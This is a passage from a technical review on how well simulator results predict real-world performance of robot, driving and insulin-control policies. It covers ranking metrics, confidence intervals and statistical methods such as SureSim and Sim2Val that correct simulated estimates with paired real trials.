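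Neither correlation shows how much a ranking mistake would cost. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For each policy, the evaluator looks at all the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in deployment success rate. MMRV is the average of these differences:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

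The table applies the measures to four imaginary simulators. In each case the five policies have deployment success rates of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85.

| Simulator | Simulated success rates | Mean difference | $r$ | $\rho$ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | +0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Squeezes the scores together | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 | +0.27 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
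| Swaps the best two | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85, 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Swaps the best and the worst | 0.85, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.45 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.32 |

The simulator that adds 10 points ranks the policies perfectly but overstates the performance of each one. The simulator that squeezes the scores together also has perfect correlations, but an evaluator would need about 5,500 rollouts of each policy for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error.

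MMRV distinguishes serious ranking mistakes from harmless ones. If the best two policies had deployment success rates of 0.84 and 0.85, swapping them would still give a Spearman correlation of 0.9, but MMRV would fall from 0.04 to 0.004. However, MMRV cannot exceed the range of the deployment scores. If all five policies' success rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, a simulator that ranks them backwards still has an MMRV of at most 0.02.

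The Pearson correlation depends heavily on which policies the evaluator includes. Suppose four policies succeed in 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% of deployment trials and in 80%, 70%, 85% and 75% of simulated ones. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth policy that always fails in both settings raises it to 0.97, even though the simulated results are no more useful for distinguishing the other four. This matters for published results because validation studies often include weak policies. One of the six policies in Li and colleagues' main comparison was a network at the very beginning of its training.

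Chance in the trials lowers the correlation between simulator and deployment scores. Suppose the policies' true success rates average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each policy has 20 deployment trials. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated rollouts, the correlation would be only about 0.44, because most of the variation in the deployment scores would be noise. If the standard deviation were 0.20, the correlation would be 0.91. A low correlation among similar policies may therefore be weak evidence against the simulator.

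### Correlation across policies and across scenarios

These measures usually compare policies by their average scores. An evaluator may also want to know which scenarios are hard for a particular policy, and a proxy that ranks policies correctly can still be wrong about this. Suppose that in deployment every policy scores 10 points above its average when a cup stands upright and 10 points below when it lies on its side, but in the simulator the effect is reversed. If the two cases are equally common, each policy's simulator average matches its deployment average, and the correlation across policies is 1. However, an evaluator using the simulator would wrongly conclude that the upright cup is the harder case for every policy.

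A simulator can also order each policy's scenarios perfectly and still rank two policies wrongly. This can happen if it adds 20 points to one policy's score in every scenario and nothing to the other's. Choosing between policies requires simulated and deployment scores to correlate across policies, while deciding which conditions a policy can handle requires them to correlate across scenarios for that policy. SureSim and Sim2Val, which correct simulated results with a few deployment trials, also need correlation across scenarios for the policy being tested.

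The evaluator measures correlation across scenarios with *paired trials*, running each scenario in both the assessment and deployment. Even with a perfect simulator, the variances used earlier (0.06 between scenarios and 0.10 within them) give a correlation of only $0.06/0.16 = 0.38$ between single runs in the two settings. Averaging five runs of each scenario in each setting raises it to $0.06/(0.06 + 0.10/5) = 0.75$.

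To study scenario effects, Li and colleagues changed the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and surrounding objects for two versions of a robot policy. Moving the camera or changing the table texture reduced performance the most, both on the real robot and in simulation. Patterned tabletops reduced the success rate by an average of 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while plain tabletops in new colours reduced it by 4% and 2%.

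*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence to compare three simulators. It tests five recent vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The table shows how much each kind of change hurt performance, averaged over the five policies. The damage is scaled separately for each policy, so that 0 is its least damaging change and 1 its most damaging.

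| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording of the instruction | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

REALM reproduces the real order, but VLA-Arena makes layout changes look far worse than unfamiliar objects. An engineer who relied on VLA-Arena to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong weakness. Its scores still had an average Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the real scores across policies, not far below REALM's 0.79. SIMPLER's row is harder to compare with the others because its scale covers only three kinds of change.

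### Simulators tuned to match a real site

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) were among the first to measure how well simulation results predict real ones and to try to improve that prediction. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles, imported it into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation policies 45 times each in both the room and the simulator. The real runs took 40.5 hours. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18.

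One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls it hit, while the real robot stopped. The policies had learned to use this sliding as a shortcut. Kadian and colleagues searched over settings for sliding and random movement errors. With both turned off, the correlation for success rose to 0.84. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. Based on the published averages for that score, the mean difference changed from an overestimate of 0.10 to an underestimate of 0.05, and MMRV fell from 0.11 to 0.04.

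These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies in the same room both to choose the settings and to measure the result. The best simulator also had no movement errors, which is odd because every real robot makes them. They suspect that their model of those errors was inaccurate.

Later work on robot arms confirmed that a simulator has to resemble the specific test site. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the correlation with results on real robots was −0.48 for scores on a general benchmark and 0.90 for scores in simulations that mirrored the real experiments.

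Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a simulator that pastes a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copies real textures onto the objects and the arm. They also adjusted the simulated motors until the arm followed recorded movements. Across six policies and three groups of tasks, simulated and real performance had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.06. Measuring how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut, did far worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.38.

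Making a simulator more realistic does not always make it more predictive. When Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers, adding a real background and realistic drawers but not a realistic robot arm worsened MMRV from 0.09 to 0.14. Making the arm realistic too improved it to 0.05. Li and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between parts of the image can confuse a policy more than an image that is artificial throughout.

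### Reconstructed scenes and video models

Building such a scene by hand takes a lot of work. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues instead make one from a short video of the real room, with less than 20 minutes of human effort. They tested five policies in six environments, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts of each policy in each environment. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.83. LIBERO, a standard benchmark, predicted the real results poorly because nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although some did well and others badly on the real robot.

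Before the simulated tests, Jain and colleagues trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, but they used the original policies in the real trials. Without the extra training, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies accurately. Too much extra training also lowered the correlation. The simulated score therefore measures a modified policy, and is useful only if the modification affects every candidate similarly. The effect was not fully uniform here, since one of the five policies still adapted to the simulator less well than the others.

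The team also varied the objects' masses and friction by up to 20% and the robot's controller settings by up to 10%. Every policy's score fell, but the correlation remained at least 0.76.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated scores with real-world results that other researchers had already collected, instead of running paired trials. For picking up objects, the Pearson correlation with results from 752 real tasks was 0.96. For opening and closing things, which had fewer real results, the correlations were also positive but less certain. This method requires no new robot time, but because the scenes do not match one to one, it can test only the ranking of policies, not the simulator's accuracy in a given scenario.

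Other researchers replace the physics engine with a video model, which generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The team adapted its Veo video model to robot data, ran the policies in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and had people judge the generated videos. The simulated results ranked the policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

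The DeepMind team then used an image editor to add new objects, toys or coloured tablecloths to the scenes, and recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower its success rate most, followed by new backgrounds, and that extra toys would lower it least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06, although four kinds of change are too few for a reliable correlation. All the policies did badly when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, so their ranking was harder to predict.

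Veo also predicted some dangerous behaviour. In one generated video the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The robot did the same when the team recreated these scenes with real props. This confirms those predictions, but measuring how many hazards Veo missed would require real trials of scenes where it predicted safe behaviour. Veo's rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in them when the gripper touched something.

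Such errors can also make the ranking wrong. Jain and colleagues tested an openly available video model, Ctrl-World, on their own tasks and measured an MMRV of 0.23, meaning that the model misranked policies with very different real performance. The two studies used different video models, policies and tasks, so the difference in results does not show how much of Veo's advantage comes from the model itself.

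### How uncertain a correlation from ten policies is

Validation studies typically use five to ten policies, and a correlation $r$ from so few is very uncertain. The standard approximation for its confidence interval uses Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ for $N$ policies. Converting the endpoints $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{N-3}$ back to the scale of $r$ gives the 95% interval.

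| Policies | 95% interval if $r = 0.6$ | 95% interval if $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

For the nine policies in Kadian and colleagues' study, the confidence interval for the correlation between simulated and real success rates is −0.55 to 0.75 before tuning and 0.41 to 0.97 afterwards. These intervals overlap, so the main reason to believe in the improvement is that tuning removed a known fault in the simulator, which let robots slide along walls, and removing it had a predictable effect. Jain and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 with an independent set of real results, but this is based on only four policies, and the interval is about 0.33 to 1.00.

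Fisher's formula assumes that the tested policies are drawn independently from the same population as the next policy, but in practice many are closely related. Three of the six policies in Li and colleagues' main comparison were the same network at different stages of training, and all eight in the Veo study were variants of one model. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

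Some published intervals show only how much the correlation might change if the same policies were tested again. Jain and colleagues, for example, calculate theirs by repeatedly resampling their recorded rollouts while keeping the same five policies, so their interval doesn't show how much the correlation might change with five other policies.

Rank correlations from five policies are no more reliable. If a simulator ranked the policies at random, the Spearman correlation would be at least 0.7 in 12% of studies and at least 0.9 in 4%. In the 2026 comparison of three simulators, VLA-Arena had a rank correlation of 1.0 when the wording of instructions changed and 0.0 when the appearance of the scene changed. Chance may account for part of that difference. The real-world ranking is also uncertain because each policy had only five real rollouts per task for each kind of change, or at most 45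 across all nine tasks.

Even a high correlation leaves considerable doubt about a new policy's success rate. Suppose ten policies have deployment success rates with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.9 with the simulator results. If the evaluator fits a straight line to the ten points and uses it to predict an eleventh policy near the middle of the range, the 95% prediction interval is about 17 percentage points either way. Twenty deployment trials of that policy would give a similar margin if its success rate were near 0.80.

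### Why validation on earlier policies may not carry over

The prediction interval assumes that the new policy responds to the simulator's errors in much the same way as the earlier policies did. SIMPLER shows how this can fail. Its average correlation was 0.92 with the policies available in 2024, but only 0.40 with the five newer ones in the 2026 comparison. The later study also used a different robot, other tasks and deliberate changes to the scenes, so the newer policies are not the only possible reason for the decline. But Jain and colleagues point out that most recent policies use a camera mounted on the robot's wrist, and a fixed background photograph can't show what a moving camera would see.

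A policy can also depend on features of the scene that earlier policies ignored. Li and colleagues found that Octo-Base, one of their policies, picked up a can in 0% of attempts when the simulated arm had its original colours, but in 29% with one of the adjusted versions. Another policy trained on the same collection of robot data was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

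He-Yang Xu and colleagues show how large such differences can be in MetaFine, a simulated test suite for precise handling. Two policies switched a device on or off in 85% and 79% of runs under normal lighting. Under harsh lighting, one still succeeded in 83% of runs and the other in only 11%. If a simulator had the wrong lighting, an evaluator who validated it on the robust policy would find almost no gap between simulation and deployment, and might then greatly misjudge the other policy.

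An evaluator can check whether a simulator's predictions hold for new policies by tuning the simulator on one group of policies and testing its predictions for another, preferably one with a different network design or different training data. A large prediction error for a held-out policy is a warning, even if it barely changes the overall correlation. Repeating the check whenever the sensors or the training method change also helps.

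### The insulin simulator

Automatic controllers for people with type 1 diabetes measure blood glucose and adjust the dose from an insulin pump. Developers usually test these controllers first on virtual patients. According to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of such controllers. The original version had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, and it simulated errors in the glucose sensor and the pump.

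Acceptance in place of animal trials is a much weaker endorsement than acceptance in place of clinical trials. Reviews also describe the evidence differently. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the simulator agreed with measurements in people, whereas *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* calls it a tool "validated only in silico" (on computers). However, the second review also reports that a 2017 version closely matched real patients' glucose readings over a whole day.

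Earlier versions of the simulator left out changes over the day in how strongly the body responds to insulin, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. A controller with a fixed dosing rule might do well in such a simulator and badly at breakfast in real life. The simulator also omitted exercise, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes.

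*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019) compares a different simulator, which does include exercise, directly with patients. The researchers matched 20 real patients with virtual twins by body weight and daily insulin requirement. Both groups had the same meals, exercise and controller, and their glucose control did not differ significantly. Resalat and colleagues conclude that developers can now use the virtual patients with any controller.

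That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study tested only one controller, so it can't provide a correlation across policies. A more aggressive controller could push glucose to levels where the simulated body responds wrongly. The study was also small. If the differences between patients and their twins in the share of time spent at healthy glucose levels had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study of 20 pairs would often miss a true average difference of 8 points.

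Developers nevertheless cite regulatory acceptance as a reason to trust results for new kinds of controller. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a controller that combines reinforcement learning with a more traditional method on 20 virtual patients. It describes the UVA/Padova simulator as having "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability" because of the FDA's approval. But the study used an open-source copy of the simulator, and the FDA approved the original long before controllers of this type existed.

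Simulators that learn from patient data need a further check. A neural network may forecast a patient's glucose well under the usual doses because those doses follow a regular pattern, but a new controller will break that pattern. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* therefore proposes testing whether a patient's digital twin (the simulator fitted to that patient) reacts plausibly when the insulin dose or carbohydrate intake changes. A plausible reaction may still be too large or too small, so trials with real patients are necessary to measure the gap between simulated and real performance.

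### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

Regulators tend to assess a simulator for a stated purpose rather than approve it for every use. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests to show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their software is correct, whether staff can use them properly, and whether they suit the conditions the vehicle will drive in. United Nations guidelines for testing automated driving include the same five points.

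Under the FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models in medical device applications, the developer first states the question to be decided, the model's role in answering it, and the harm that a wrong answer could cause. A model that supplies most of the evidence for a high-risk decision needs stronger validation than one that only supplements clinical data.

Neither the European rules nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum correlation. A universal threshold would make little sense, since a simulator with a correlation of 1 can still overstate every policy's success rate by 10 percentage points. For a release decision, the manufacturer has to show how large the error in the success rate could be for conditions and controllers like those it wants to approve.

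## Correcting simulated results with a few paired deployment trials

If the evaluator can run a few deployment trials of the policy under test, those trials show how far off the simulator is for that policy, and the evaluator can correct the simulated result by that amount. This works even with an inaccurate simulator, as long as the policy struggles in roughly the same scenarios in simulation as on the real system. Otherwise the correction is so noisy that the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator.

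### Adding the average paired difference

The evaluator draws scenarios at random from the deployment distribution. In $n$ of them, the policy runs both in deployment, with score $Y_i$, and in the simulator, with score $Z_i$. In $k$ others, usually many more, it runs only in the simulator, with score $Z'_j$. The estimate is the average of the simulation-only scores plus the average paired difference:

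$$\hat J = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Z'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - Z_i).$$

All the scenarios come from the same distribution, so every simulated score has the same mean, $J_A$. The expected value of the estimate is therefore $J_A + (J_D - J_A) = J_D$. The simulator's average bias cancels, whatever its size or direction. What remains is the variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - Z)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{k}.$$

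Running more simulations reduces only the second term. The first term depends on how much the difference varies between scenarios, so a simulator that overstates every score by exactly 0.10 is as useful as one with no error.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 deployment trials and in 18 of the 20 paired simulations. In 2,000 further simulations, its success rate is 0.91. The average paired difference is $(16-18)/20 = -0.10$, so the corrected estimate is $0.91 - 0.10 = 0.81$. This estimate is more precise if the two simulated failures occurred in scenarios where the real robot also failed.

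| Simulated failures that match a real one | Pairs that disagree | Variance of the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.0045 | 0.07 |
| One | 4 | 0.0095 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 6 | 0.0145 | 0.12 |
| Real trials alone | not applicable | 0.0080 | 0.09 |

The correction helps only if both failures match. Running more simulations would not make it help in the other two cases, because the 2,000 extra simulations add only 0.00004 to the variance.

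Statisticians introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, for studies that combine a few careful measurements with many predictions from a trained model. Badithela and colleagues give the example of classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a computer vision model labels the rest. In policy evaluation, deployment trials serve as the human labels and simulations as the model's predictions.

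### Choosing how much of the correction to apply

The estimate also equals $\bar Y + (\bar Z' - \bar Z)$, the deployment average plus an adjustment for which scenarios happened to be paired. In the example, the robot's simulated success rate was 0.90 in the paired scenarios and 0.91 in general. The 20 paired scenarios were therefore slightly harder than average in the simulator, so the evaluator raises the real result from 0.80 to 0.81.

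If the simulator is a poor guide to which scenarios are hard, the evaluator should make a smaller adjustment. The method of *control variates* multiplies it by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\hat J_\beta = \bar Y + \beta\,(\bar Z' - \bar Z).$$

A control variate is a cheap measurement, here the simulated score, that correlates with an expensive one. The bracket is zero on average, so any $\beta$ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. If the real and simulated scores have standard deviations $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_Z$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance is

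$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\beta\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_Z + \beta^2\sigma_Z^2\big) + \frac{\beta^2\sigma_Z^2}{k}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best coefficient, and substituting it back gives the smallest possible variance:

$$\beta^* = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\rho\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_Z}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat J_{\beta^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\Big(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{k}{k+n}\Big).$$

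Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive these formulas for testing cars and robots. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the number of ordinary deployment trials with the same variance. For 20 pairs, the results are:

| Correlation | 20 extra simulations | 200 extra simulations | 2,000 extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 36 | 39 |
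| 0.95 | 36 | 111 | 188 |

The formula squares the correlation, so a weak correlation gives almost no benefit. Running many simulations is worthwhile only when the correlation is very high.

Simply adding the average difference amounts to setting $\beta = 1$. With plenty of simulation, this beats real trials alone only if $\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_Z^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_Z < \sigma_Y^2$, which means

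$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_Z}{2\sigma_Y}.$$

If the two settings have equal variances, the correlation must exceed one half. In the robot example the simulated scores vary less, so the threshold is 0.375. The correlations in the three cases are 0.67, 0.25 and −0.17, so only the first exceeds the threshold. A correlation of 0.67 is the highest possible here, because the policy failed only twice in simulation but four times on the real robot. With pass-or-fail scores, a difference in success rates therefore limits how useful the simulator can be.

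Chance within each run also lowers the correlation, which was only 0.38 for single runs in the earlier example of a perfect simulator. The paired differences in that example have a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the real scores, so applying the full correction would give a worse estimate than using the real scores alone. Averaging 20 simulated runs of each scenario raises the correlation to 0.59. With the best coefficient, 20 pairs then give as precise an estimate as 30 real trials, compared with 23 when each scenario is simulated once.

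The evaluator has to estimate $\beta^*$ from the pairs, which adds error. For normally distributed scores, fitting the coefficient to 20 pairs increases the variance by about 6%. That would cancel most of the 9% reduction available at a correlation of 0.3.

### SureSim and the toy kitchen objects

Badithela and colleagues call their version of prediction-powered inference SureSim. They tested it on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They reproduced the laboratory's robot, cameras, table texture and background in the simulator. The simulation-only runs used more than 2,100 objects from an existing library of 3D models.

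One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on other objects. The other was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model that the team had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Scores included partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. To raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, the team used the same random seed in both settings. For each real start position, they also simulated 20 positions within a 2 cm square around it and averaged the scores.

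The table shows the results with 60 pairs, averaged over 100 random selections of pairs.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four start positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three start positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

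The last two rows use the same policy, robot and simulator, and differ only in the removal of the fourth start position, which was harder than the others both in simulation and on the real robot. Most of the correlation seems to have come from that difference in difficulty. Without the fourth position, the real robot's average score was 0.98, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining failures. A simulator that is useful for a varied test can therefore be useless for a narrow one.

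Pairing also saves fewer real trials than the variances suggest. For the tomato policy, the paired differences had 48% less variance than the real scores, which would normally make a confidence interval about 28% narrower. The 90% interval shrank by only 14%, from 0.187 to 0.160. A likely reason is that SureSim's interval is valid for any sample size and has to allow for the wider range of the corrected scores, since a difference between two scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each pair in this test also required five physical runs with one object, so the 60 pairs took 300 runs.

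For $\pi_0$ with four start positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulations. Badithela and colleagues recommend checking that the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores before running large-scale simulations. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes this rule as exact, but it applies only to the full correction. With a well-chosen coefficient, a weaker correlation can still give a small gain.

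In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng wrote their own version of SureSim because the original code was not available. With 20 extra simulations, its estimates were less accurate than the plain average of the real trials. With more pairs, or with 3,200 extra simulations, they were usually more accurate than that average. Chen, Mahboob and Weng did not tune their version's settings extensively, and they regard SureSim's guaranteed intervals as its main strength, rather than the accuracy of its single estimate.

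### Sim2Val on recorded drives and a walking robot

The largest gains come from Sim2Val's tests on real driving. Luo and colleagues used a simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive from its sensor data and lets the driving policy run through it again. For 138 drives through intersections, they measured the car's smallest distance to another vehicle in reality and in the reconstruction, and found a correlation of 0.995 between the two. Adding 781 further simulations reduced the variance of the estimated mean by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 drives to reach the same variance. Across two measures and two types of road, the variance reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%.

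These conditions favour a high correlation, because each simulation starts from a recording of the same drive, made with the same policy. The distance to the nearest car also depends heavily on the traffic in the recording, so two runs of the scene can agree closely even if the policy behaves somewhat differently. A pass-or-fail measure of a rare mistake would probably correlate less well.

A test with a four-legged robot gave a very different result. The robot was told to move at a certain speed and direction, and the score was its average error over two seconds. In 200 pairs, the correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%.

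Luo and colleagues then trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. The model's predictions, which had a correlation of 0.62 with the real errors, replaced the simulator's output as the control variate. Much of the improvement may come from the command, since the simulated error alone barely predicted the real error. Using the command is valid because a control variate can be any easily obtained measurement that correlates with the real score.

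The higher correlation helped only slightly, because the pairs used for training can't also be used for the estimate. The variance fell by 6%, which is equivalent to adding about 13 trials. Luo and colleagues state that the same reduction would have required 38% more real tests without simulation. The 38% comes from comparing 200 ordinary trials with the 145 pairs needed at a correlation of 0.62, and it excludes the 50 pairs that trained the model, which bring the total to 195. Using a quarter of the pairs for training is worthwhile here only if it raises the correlation above about 0.59.

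Training data from elsewhere avoids this drawback. In a third experiment, Luo and colleagues used a low-compute driving simulator, in which other cars follow fixed paths, to improve estimates from a high-compute one in which they react. They trained the model partly on other types of scenario. For one measure in scenes near long vehicles, the plain control variate needed 350 pairs to match 715 runs of the high-compute simulator alone, and the trained model reduced this to 303 pairs.

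### Extensions published in 2026

A developer may have thousands of results that can't be paired with runs of the current policy because they come from an earlier version or another city. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on such data to predict the score from a description of the scenario. It averages the network's predictions over many scenarios from the deployment distribution, then adds the average prediction error in a set of real trials not used for training. The real trials correct the network's average error even when the network is badly biased. On driving and robot-arm tasks, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, equivalent to running 62% more real trials.

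The MetaFine test suite applies prediction-powered inference as a standard protocol that laboratories can share. The platform sets the distribution of scenarios and assigns each laboratory the ones to run on a real robot. The laboratory scans its workspace with a phone to build the simulated scene. He-Yang Xu and colleagues tried this on two policies for grasping an E-shaped block. For each policy, they ran three sets of 20 paired trials, 1,000 extra simulations, and 300 real rollouts as a reference.

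| | $\pi_{0.5}$, real only | $\pi_{0.5}$, corrected | $\pi_0$, real only | $\pi_0$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 pairs | 75% | 70% | 65% | 57% |
| Second 20 pairs | 55% | 66% | 65% | 57% |
| Third 20 pairs | 75% | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| 300 real rollouts | 65.0% | | 60.3% | |

The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 5.8 to 2.9 for $\pi_0$. He-Yang Xu and colleagues present this as the main benefit of the protocol, but three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably.

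Their counts of individual outcomes, however, suggest that the correction did not make the estimates more precise. For $\pi_{0.5}$, 12 of the 60 pairs succeeded only in reality and 7 only in simulation, so the paired differences had a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes. With that variance, corrected estimates from 20 pairs should have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 10 points for the 20 real trials alone. For $\pi_0$, both figures are about 11 points. The close agreement between the corrected estimates was therefore probably luck. The correlation between real and simulated outcomes was 0.32 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 0.48 for $\pi_0$. With the best coefficient, the 20 pairs would have given estimates about as precise as 22 and 26 real trials, respectively.

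Another extension, *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026), applies the correction while a network learns the values of individual states and actions. The network normally learns by comparing its prediction for a state and action with the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Adding simulated steps to the training data provides more examples, but the simulator's wrong dynamics bias the learned values.

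Hemo and colleagues instead reset the simulator to each real state, repeat the action there and compute the squared prediction error for the simulated next state as well. They subtract a fraction $\lambda$ of this simulated error from the real one, then add back the same fraction of its average over many other simulated steps. These steps need weights because the policy visits different states in the simulator than in reality. If the weights are correct, the average learning signal is the same as with real data alone, and errors in the simulated dynamics affect only the variance.

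The experiments used a simulated humanoid as the "real" robot and a second simulator with altered gravity as the imperfect proxy. The corrected method had a lower error than real data alone at every sample size. Mixing real and simulated data without correction did best with the smallest real dataset, where variance matters most, but the corrected method did better after about 2,000 real samples. Because the "real" robot was simulated, its exact state was easy to copy. On a physical robot, the evaluator would have to estimate any part of the state that the sensors do not measure. The weights also have to be estimated in practice, and errors in them can bring back some bias.

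### Whether the intervals hold in small samples

Badithela and colleagues object that when there are few pairs, Sim2Val's confidence intervals may contain the true value less often than stated. Sim2Val estimates the variance from the pairs and uses it in Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of an error larger than $a$ by $\mathrm{Var}(\hat J)/a^2$. The inequality holds for the true variance, but the estimate may be too small.

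As an extreme example, suppose the simulator's success rate is 0.91 and the real one is 0.86, because the real robot fails in 5% of scenarios that the simulated one completes. In 36% of tests with 20 pairs, all the pairs agree. The estimated correlation is then 1, and with 2,000 extra simulations the 95% Chebyshev interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.94. This interval excludes the true rate of 0.86, even though 20 matching pairs are compatible with disagreement in up to 13.9% of scenarios.

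Badithela and colleagues also found the problem in larger samples, when they generated 100 pairs of artificial scores with a known mean and a correlation of 0.97. As the number of extra simulations grew, the control-variate intervals at the lower confidence levels contained the mean less often than they should have. SureSim's intervals met the stated rate throughout. The control-variate intervals were both valid and narrower than SureSim's only at 99% confidence, and an evaluator with real data can't tell whether that holds for their data.

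Chebyshev intervals are already wide, extending 3.2 estimated standard errors either way at 90% confidence, compared with 1.6 for intervals based on the normal distribution. Luo and colleagues also allow the normal approximation and note that it usually gives the narrowest intervals, but it leaves much less room for error if the variance is underestimated.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that using the same pairs to fit the coefficient and compute the estimate introduces a very small bias, which using separate data would remove. Badithela and colleagues reply that splitting the data does not solve the problem, because even an unbiased variance estimate can be too low in a particular test.

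SureSim avoids estimating the variance in this way by applying the betting method to the corrected scores. This requires scores with known limits, and the distance to another car has no natural maximum. SureSim is the safer choice for 20 pass-or-fail pairs, but estimating the variance is less of a problem with over a hundred pairs of continuous measurements, such as the driving data. An evaluator who wants both a fitted coefficient and a guaranteed interval can fit $\beta$ to an earlier version's data, fix it, and then apply the betting method to the new pairs.

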